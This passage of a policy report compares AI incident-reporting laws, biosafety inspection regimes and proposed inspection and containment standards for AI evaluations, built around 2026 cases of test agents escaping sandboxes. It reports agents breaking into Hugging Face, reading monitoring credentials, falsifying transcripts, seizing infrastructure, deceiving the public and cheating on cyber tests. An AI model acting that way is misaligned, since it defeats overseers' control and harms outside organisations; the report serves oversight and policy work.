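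Aviation offers the best-known evidence that protecting people who report mistakes helps. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept their reports confidential and promised not to punish them for mistakes they reported. Controllers could still face punishment for failing to report. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the promise alone.

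In the United States, pilots can send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power over their licences. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats what triggers a report, whether the reporter is anonymous and what action follows as separate design choices. American lawmakers have so far given AI developers a confidential reporting channel, but its trigger comes much later than in biology.

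### The AI reporting laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents". Any of these qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
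- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

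New York's law defines an incident the same way as California's but sets a shorter reporting deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the earlier bill also covered incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. Lawmakers narrowed it to match California's law more closely (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting.

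The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies that sign it two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, while Meta refused.

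| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Reportable incident | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law |
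| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

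The American fines are small. California's apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that could face it. New York's bill originally set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million.

### Applying the laws to the summer's incidents

Nobody died or was injured in the OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI cases, and no known damage came close to $1 billion. The only SB 53 clause that could still apply is therefore the one on deceiving the developer.

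Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also cites the law's exclusion for evaluations.

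The exclusion is narrower than that suggests. It covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, and on 19 July agents read credentials for its security monitoring tool. To bring the case under SB 53, the state would need to show that the agents used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state has a credible argument, but OpenAI could reasonably have reached the same conclusion as Snow.

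The other two cases are clearer. Anthropic has not described any attempt by its models to deceive the company. At AISI, Mythos 5 deceived members of the public, but SB 53 covers only deception aimed at the model's developer. An agent can therefore use fake identities to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code without triggering a report.

The RAISE Act has the same definition, so the results would be the same. New York's earlier bill might well have covered all three cases. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his previous bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the OpenAI incident.

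The EU rules come closest to requiring a report. A break-in at a company's production systems looks like the kind of event that the Code gives providers five days to report. But the Act's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a model's release, and an unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity at Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had good reason to report as a precaution, though the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August.

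If every one of these rules had covered the incidents, the reports would have been due on these dates:

| Case | Discovery | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | US select agent form, 7 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 27 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 29 July | 31 July | 8 August |
| AISI | 28 July | 31 July | 2 August | 4 August | 12 August |

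OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, ahead of all four deadlines. Anthropic published on 30 July, which would have been too late for New York and the EU, though it could have told a regulator privately before then. The AISI dates assume that the developers learned of the incident on the day AISI did.

### Contractors and government testers

SB 53 places the duty to report on the company that trained the model. If a reportable incident involved Claude on Irregular's machines, Anthropic would have to report it, but its 15 days to do so would start only when Anthropic discovered the incident. Irregular would have no duty under SB 53 to report it, unless it had trained a frontier model of its own. A contractor that noticed an incident and didn't tell the developer could delay the report indefinitely.

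AISI is in the same position as Irregular, since it tests other organisations' models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body, so it would probably not bind a government tester, even one that had trained a model. The EU duty also falls on the model's provider. Anthropic and OpenAI might have to report what their models did at AISI, but AISI itself would not have to.

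Anyone can voluntarily submit a report in California. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for developers and members of the public. Hugging Face could have used the portal in July, although it did not yet know that the intruder came from an OpenAI test.

A better rule would require whichever organisation first notices an incident or near miss to report it, whether that is the developer, the contractor or a government institute. The organisations involved could agree on a joint report afterwards.

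### Where the time went

The deadlines above cover only a small part of the delay in Anthropic's case. The earliest incidents it found on 24 July had happened in April, 85 to 114 days earlier. It then took three days to notify Irregular and contact the three affected organisations, and another three to publish. The fourth incident, from January, became public in September, at least seven months after it happened.

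Anthropic would have reported at most a few days sooner under a shorter deadline, but could have reported months sooner if it had been required to search the transcripts after every evaluation. Without that requirement, a deadline that starts at discovery gives testers a reason not to look, because they only have to report what they find.

Responders at OpenAI discovered part of the problem on 27 June. If that had been a reportable near miss with a 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have had a report by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The regulator might not have acted on it, but someone outside the company could have asked why the run was continuing.

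Some incidents may still be missing from the public record. Mission Local cites Reuters reporting that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

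### Voluntary sharing of near misses

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, recommends voluntary channels rather than compulsory reporting for most near misses. Its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), defines sharing as a continuing, voluntary exchange of knowledge, reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and response as the work of containing the incident. The brief argues that broad legal triggers would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties.

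The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to file the reports, but the concern about volume is reasonable. AISI found that one model tried to cheat in about 14% of its cyber test runs, and a regulator would learn little from a separate report on each attempt.

Experience in biology suggests that a narrower reporting trigger can keep the number of reports manageable. Canada had about one incident report for every six licences in 2024. For AI tests, the trigger could be an agent reaching a system outside its permitted list, taking control of its sandbox's host or gaining access to the credentials that protect a barrier. Testers could also file one report per fault instead of one per run, so Anthropic's four runs against the same company would need a single report.

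The voluntary channel has been partly tested. The Forum's six members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements but does not describe them in its brief. A contractor's network with an unintended internet connection does not clearly fit any of the three categories. Members may have exchanged warnings in private, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its search.

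The Forum's argument about deadlines is stronger. If a report must explain the root cause within three days, companies will guess. Canada avoids this by asking for a quick notice first and a fuller account later.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI, building on systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program. That registry would not cover cyber evaluations, but a similar one could. Irregular's environment was involved in incidents at three developers, and a registry that recorded the supplier of each environment could have shown the connection as soon as the second report arrived.

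### What to make public

Publishing everything immediately would be a mistake, because a full transcript may contain a victim's credentials or describe an unpatched flaw. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect the affected organisations. AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity before publishing, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted.

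Secrecy has drawbacks too. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised yearly totals. The summer's incidents would have appeared months later as a small number, with no indication of which barrier failed, so the published total would not have prompted anyone to check an internet connection.

The tester should notify the affected organisations first. The two that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing, so they could not have changed their passwords or decided whether they had to warn their customers. The tester should then notify others that use the same component for testing, and can publish a summary once the immediate danger is over.

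Companies also have some reason to worry about legal exposure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack after the company had disclosed it. A developer that never searched its transcripts faces no such investigation. Denmark's approach would partly correct this disincentive to look for and report incidents. Regulators would not fine a tester for what it revealed in a timely and honest near-miss report, but would fine it for concealment. The protection should not cover recklessness or stop victims from claiming compensation, since they did not agree to take part in the test.

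### A minimum report

SB 53 asks for four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could answer all four without naming the barrier that failed. A more useful form would still be short enough to complete during an incident:

| Field | Due |
|---|---|
| The developer, the tester, the contractor and a contact who can answer questions | 72 hours |
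| When the incident began, when someone noticed it and when the runs stopped, with any uncertainty | 72 hours |
| The model version, and whether its safeguards and safety training were in place | 72 hours |
| The type of task, the containment tier and the permitted outbound access | 72 hours |
| Which barrier failed, and who else uses the same component | 72 hours |
| What the agent reached, and whether the tester has told the owners | 72 hours |
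| Who or what noticed the incident | 72 hours |
| How many runs the tester searched, how it searched them and which runs it left out | 30 days |
| Why the barrier failed, and why nobody stopped the agent sooner | 30 days |
| What the tester has repaired, and how it checked the repair | 30 days |

The tester could answer "unknown" in the first stage and correct the report later. The form does not need to describe the attack technique. If a software supplier needs those details to fix a flaw, the tester can send them separately.

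If Anthropic and AISI had both listed the runs they searched and the runs they left out, readers could see how much of the gap between their rates came from differences in the search. The question about shared components is the most urgent. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders could have answered it by naming the package service and listing the other work that depended on it.

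## Inspectors, licences and independent investigations

A tester can report only the faults it knows about. Inspectors may find others if they have the right to enter and know what to look for. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have had such inspectors for decades, with mixed results, but AI testers have almost none.

### Licensing a laboratory

The CDC and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory's application to register lists the agents, the rooms, the work and the people, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access to the agents. Registration lasts up to three years and covers only what the application lists, so a laboratory needs approval to add an agent or a room.

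Inspectors can visit without warning and copy any relevant records. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the Program can demand corrections, suspend its registration or revoke it. A suspended laboratory must stop the affected work at once and keep its agents secure. The Program can also refer a case to federal investigators, who can seek fines or criminal charges.

In Britain, the workplace safety regulator, HSE, handles most of this. A laboratory must notify HSE before it first works with the more dangerous human pathogens. The laboratory also needs formal consent for the riskiest genetic modification and a licence to work with the most serious animal diseases. HSE's inspectors can enter at any reasonable time, take samples and documents, and order that a room stay undisturbed while they examine it. They can also require people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against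 the person who gave them.

An HSE inspector who finds a breach can set a deadline for fixing it. If an activity risks serious injury, the inspector can stop it with a prohibition notice. The employer can appeal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless a tribunal lifts it.

### Smallpox in Birmingham

In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She died on 11 September and is the last person known to have died of the disease. She had worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory run by the virologist Henry Bedson.

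The WHO wanted fewer laboratories to hold the virus, and its inspectors had told Bedson that his facilities did not meet its standards. But according to the official inquiry, led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter, the inspectors recommended only a few changes in procedure. A British advisory group on dangerous pathogens had inspected the laboratory twice and let the work continue. The laboratory was due to close at the end of the year, and Bedson was hurrying to finish his research. He had told the WHO that the amount of work was falling, although it had risen.

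The WHO could not close a British laboratory, and the advisory group could only make recommendations. Both relied partly on what Bedson told them. An inspector who had compared his figures with the laboratory's records might have noticed the increase.

HSE prosecuted the university and lost. Shooter thought the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but the defence disputed this, and nobody has established how Parker caught it. From 1981, British laboratories were legally required to notify HSE before working with the most dangerous pathogens.

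### Wastewater at Fort Detrick

In July 2019, the CDC suspended the registration of the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which studies Ebola and other select agents. Flooding in May 2018 had ruined the steam plant that sterilised the institute's wastewater, and the institute had switched to a chemical system. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found mechanical problems and leaks in the new system, and found that staff did not consistently follow safety procedures.

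The institute had to stop all its select agent work. It said nobody had fallen ill and nothing dangerous had escaped from the site. It restarted some of the work in November and regained its full registration in March 2020.

This inspection worked much better than the ones in Birmingham. The inspectors came from a different department, had clear legal power to stop the work, and used it against a laboratory that the military considered essential. But the institute was already using the new system when the inspectors found the faults. They might have found them sooner if the rules had required inspectors to approve a replacement barrier before anyone relied on it. The CDC also declined at first to explain the suspension publicly, citing national security, so other laboratories with similar equipment could learn little from it.

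### The Callaghan review

Before the foot-and-mouth leak of 2007, Defra, the British environment ministry, wrote the rules for animal pathogens and licensed and inspected the site at Pirbright. It was also a major customer for the research there, so an inspector who demanded expensive repairs could have been adding to the ministry's own costs. This was a problem even if no inspector was lenient, because outsiders could not be sure of that.

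The government asked Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the Health and Safety Commission, to review the arrangement. In his December 2007 report, he recommended that HSE take over inspection and enforcement, and that a single set of rules cover human and animal pathogens. HSE began inspecting the animal laboratories in 2008, but merging the rules was much harder.

### The 2025 executive order

President Trump's May 2025 executive order on the safety of biological research relies on funding more than on inspection. It covers "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The order ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until a new policy was ready. An institution that breaks the new terms can lose federal life-science grants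 for up to five years.

The White House missed its own 120-day deadline for the policy. The National Institutes of Health meanwhile suspended dozens of studies, and some scientists objected that the definition was too vague to apply consistently. The order also asked officials for a plan to oversee research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws if existing powers were too weak.

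The threat of losing grants would have little effect on a large AI company. The government could attach similar conditions to its contracts with AI developers, but those conditions would not bind a company that did not want the contracts.

### Complaints about inspectors

Critics often complain that inspectors check what is easy to check. Dugway was a registered laboratory while it was shipping live anthrax certified as dead. In 2017, GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Select Agent Program had not formally assessed which activities were riskiest, so its inspections might miss them. Scientists also complained about the time inspectors spent on inventories. Counting vials is weak protection against theft, because someone can take a few cells and grow a new culture.

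Laboratories have also complained that inspectors interpret the same rule differently. The Program has responded with joint training and shared checklists, which make inspections more consistent but may encourage the box-ticking that other critics dislike. A reasonable compromise is a short compulsory checklist, with the rest of the visit left to the judgment of an inspector who knows the work.

The third criticism is that agencies inspect themselves. The CDC and the Agriculture Department both own laboratories that hold select agents, and GAO found that the Program was not fully independent of them. To reduce the conflict, APHIS leads inspections of CDC laboratories and the CDC leads inspections of Agriculture Department laboratories. This is better than self-inspection, but each agency still has a reason to be lenient, because the other will soon inspect it.

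Finally, some private laboratories fall outside the system. The select agent rules apply to everyone, but they don't cover many serious pathogens, including the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Federal funders are the main enforcers of the national biosafety manual. In December 2022, a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming from a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. No federal inspector had been responsible for finding it. But its operators had ignored the rules that did apply to them, so a new licence requirement might not have made them easier to find.

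### Who can inspect an AI evaluation

No AI developer needs a licence comparable to a select agent registration to test a model's hacking skills. Several bodies can examine some part of an evaluation, but their powers are limited:

| Body | Authority | What it can examine | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government's AI testing centre | Voluntary agreements | Models, before release | None |
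| EU's AI Office | AI Act | Documents and models from companies that sell in the EU | None directly; it can restrict a model on the EU market |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Evidence that a law has been broken | Only through a court or a settlement |
| Congress | Letters, hearings and subpoenas | Documents and testimony | None |
| California's verification organisations, from 2028 | Agreement with the developer | Whatever the agreement covers | None |
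| METR and other outside researchers | Agreement with the developer | Whatever the agreement covers | None |

The American centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. These agreements concern what a model can do, not whether the developer's own test environment is sealed. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said the centre should publish what it is testing for. The White House then finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills, weeks after the summer's breaches (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration has not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing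 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The centre would struggle to carry out many inspections anyway. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Callaghan's objection to Defra applies here too, since the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

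California has gone further towards creating a profession of AI inspectors. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), signed into law on 9 September, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. They can lose their designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

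SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an inspector. Developers have some incentive to do so, because a court can consider an audit when deciding whether a developer is liable for harm. But a careless developer can still avoid inspection, and any developer that agrees to it can choose its inspector. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises this dependence on company-run tests and company-chosen assessors, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

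Senators and state attorneys general can demand answers after an incident, but most have no staff who could examine a sandbox. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in ahead of a planned Senate subcommittee investigation, IAPP reported. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that state attorneys general already have commitments from OpenAI covering decisions such as how to supervise an untested model and when to resume testing. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR.

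### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to an outside inspection so far took place at OpenAI's offices. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there in July and August 2026 investigating how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

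OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents and the test. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Under the same terms, a laboratory inspector could study how a pathogen spread but could not check whether the ventilation worked.

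The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and each time they learned that they had been missing a lot:

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Most of the relevant activity was missing |
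| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete for the agreed dates |

The researchers discovered the gap by picking random messages from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, they found the writer of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the third visit, the researchers matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent. Even with only one miss in 100, agents missing from the transcripts could have written almost 5% of the messages. The check is still a good one, and any inspector could copy it.

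The missing transcripts changed the findings. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some records. If they had published after the planned two days, readers would not have known that the transcripts needed checking.

Even then, the researchers could not read all of the transcripts, which were very long and numbered over a thousand. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. The agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it. An inspector should use at least one model from a different developer for this work, and leave enough time to read a random sample by hand.

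OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld technical details of how its test machines reset. METR says it marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

METR did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and it says this affected some of its choices while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Refusing a fee did not make it fully independent, because it still needed OpenAI's permission to return. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not need to consider whether developers would let it in.

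### OpenAI's side, and what METR wants next

OpenAI had no obligation to allow an outside investigation. It gave the outside researchers transcripts that it says were unredacted, let them question nine of its own researchers, and raised their limit on model use tenfold. When METR asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation and replied that assembling the data would take substantial extra time. The outside researchers could not run the main model involved, but OpenAI says it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

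OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Their work covers some of the security questions that METR's agreement left out. But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, so its role was closer to a consultant's, hired by a laboratory before an inspection.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR proposed just before it reached the agreement: developers should log incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and independent researchers should lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the industry. The investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and permission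 to search the training data. Ideally, they would also see what happens when developers train a model without certain parts of that data.

At OpenAI, METR eventually got most of the first two. It did not get the main model or the training data, so it could describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not how training had produced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

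Developers can provide deeper access when they choose to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models earlier in the year for a broader risk assessment. The companies did this before a major incident, when they had less to lose from the findings.

### The October dismissals

Outside investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

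OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and nobody explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the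 company.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, and an employee can break a rule while trying to help an investigator. Whichever account is true, other employees may now hesitate to answer an outsider's questions.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, but it does not list private groups such as METR. Any agreement for an outside investigation should therefore state in writing which employees can speak to the investigators, what they can share, and that the company will not punish them for it. HSE's power to require answers gives workers better protection, because they can truthfully say they had no choice.

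### What an AI inspector would need

An inspector who visits once a year would miss most faults in an AI test environment. Suppose the visit falls on a random day. The chance that it coincides with a fault lasting *d* days is:

P(visit during the fault) = d / 365

OpenAI's agents had a route to the internet for 39 days, from 26 May until the package service crashed on 4 July. A yearly inspection would have had an 11% chance of falling within that period. Four evenly spaced visits a year would raise the chance to 43%, but the inspector would still have to test the right service. More frequent visits would help, but an inspector would do better to check that the tester's own safeguards work every day and to have continuous access to their results.

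For that, the inspector would need to see:

- a current map of every service the sandbox can reach, with the names of the people who can change its settings;
- the results of the isolation checks before each run, and the means to repeat them from inside the sandbox;
- transcripts that the inspector selects, and network logs that agents cannot alter;
- past alerts, including those that staff dismissed, and the reasons for dismissing them;
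- contracts with the companies that supply or host the environment.

The list of dismissed alerts may be the most useful, because an inspector who examined only the test environment could not have learned of OpenAI's alert on 27 June.

An inspector should also be able to stop the affected runs immediately, order the tester to preserve the evidence and forbid a restart until the repairs pass a test. As with HSE's prohibition notices, filing an appeal should not allow the work to restart. The order should normally cover only the runs that share the faulty component, because inspectors would rarely use a power as drastic as shutting down a whole company.

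OpenAI is writing clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It needs these rules because its own staff will nearly always be able to act faster than an inspector. But the on-call staff who let the June evaluation continue worked for the company that wanted the results. An outside inspector would have less reason to assume the test was safe when that was in doubt.

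Developers will worry about trade secrets, and an inspector's files would attract attackers because they would describe the weaknesses of several companies. SB 813 has a useful redaction rule that could also apply to inspection reports. A verification organisation can remove sensitive details from the documents it submits, but it must describe and justify each removal as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Inspectors should examine the most sensitive material on the tester's own machines and take away as little as possible.

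### Inspecting a government tester

UK AISI, which is part of a government department, investigated its own July incident, published the findings and decided when to resume. The National Cyber Security Centre helped improve AISI's controls, so it is a poor choice to certify that they work. AISI was more open than most companies, but Callaghan's review of Defra made clear that even an open organisation needs an inspector.

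Ordinary British safety law would only partly solve the problem. The Health and Safety Executive can inspect government laboratories, but it cannot prosecute a government department or serve it with a binding prohibition notice. It can issue only a formal censure or a notice that the department agrees to respect. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office can examine a federal testing centre's records and report to Congress, but it cannot stop an evaluation run.

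The British and American testers could inspect each other, as the CDC and APHIS do. They have the technical knowledge, and their staff could obtain clearance for secret work. But they carry out joint assessments and may not want to embarrass a partner. A separate regulator would be better, with power over both government and private testers and a duty to publish its findings once the faults are fixed.

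Developers can insist on outside inspections without a new law. AISI cannot test an unreleased model unless the company supplies it, so Anthropic or OpenAI could withhold a model until an outside inspector has checked the test environment. AISI could also require an outside inspection before joining a test on a developer's machines.

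## A draft containment standard applied to one evaluation

Australia and the United States published advice on containing AI tests in the months after the summer's incidents, and Britain announced that it would help develop such advice. None of it creates a legal duty.

### What governments advise

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests in which an agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, and tests with safeguards reduced or switched off. It applies to the whole set-up, including monitoring and staff procedures, but not to agents in everyday business use. The agency wrote it mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and advises them to:

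- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- keep permissions narrow and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly;
- test the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test;
- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of past incidents to later tests.

The guidance complements the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a broader document that the agency wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners. This year the agency also added controls to its general security manual which say that each application should have credentials that it shares with no other application or environment (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OpenAI's shared login for its package service would not have met that recommendation.

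The American guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers training as well as evaluation. It contains ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting. It advises testers, where possible, to discard infrastructure after one use and limit network access to approved destinations. Any traffic an agent needs should go through a monitored gateway. Testers should also hold drills, build a way to stop agents quickly, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

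Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want executives to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, and warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier that month that leading developers do almost exactly this because their tests produce too much data for people to read.

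The American definitions may be the most useful part. A "control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits, even if they affect nobody outside. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By the first definition, OpenAI already had an incident on 27 June, when its responders found agents using the package service to move through the network. California officials, by contrast, decided that even the later break-in at Hugging Face did not meet their law's reporting threshold. The American agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work.

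Britain has published less detail. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help companies develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to mandate requirements. It has little power to do so anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models. The government has since tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

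An international standard is probably further off. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from ten governments' testing bodies, but that was on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds have urged the US administration to make safety standards and independent testing compulsory.

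### A draft with three tiers

The official advice covers most of the right subjects, but testers still have to decide how strict to be for a particular test. The table below illustrates how a standard could settle that. No agency or company has adopted this draft, and its cut-offs are untested judgements.

A tester assigns a tier to the test, not to the model. The tester rates the test on capability, safeguards, runs and outbound access, then uses the highest of the four tiers. Each tier includes all the requirements of the tiers below it.

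| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Fails expert-level cyber tasks | Completes some expert-level tasks | Untested successor to a model that completes expert-level tasks |
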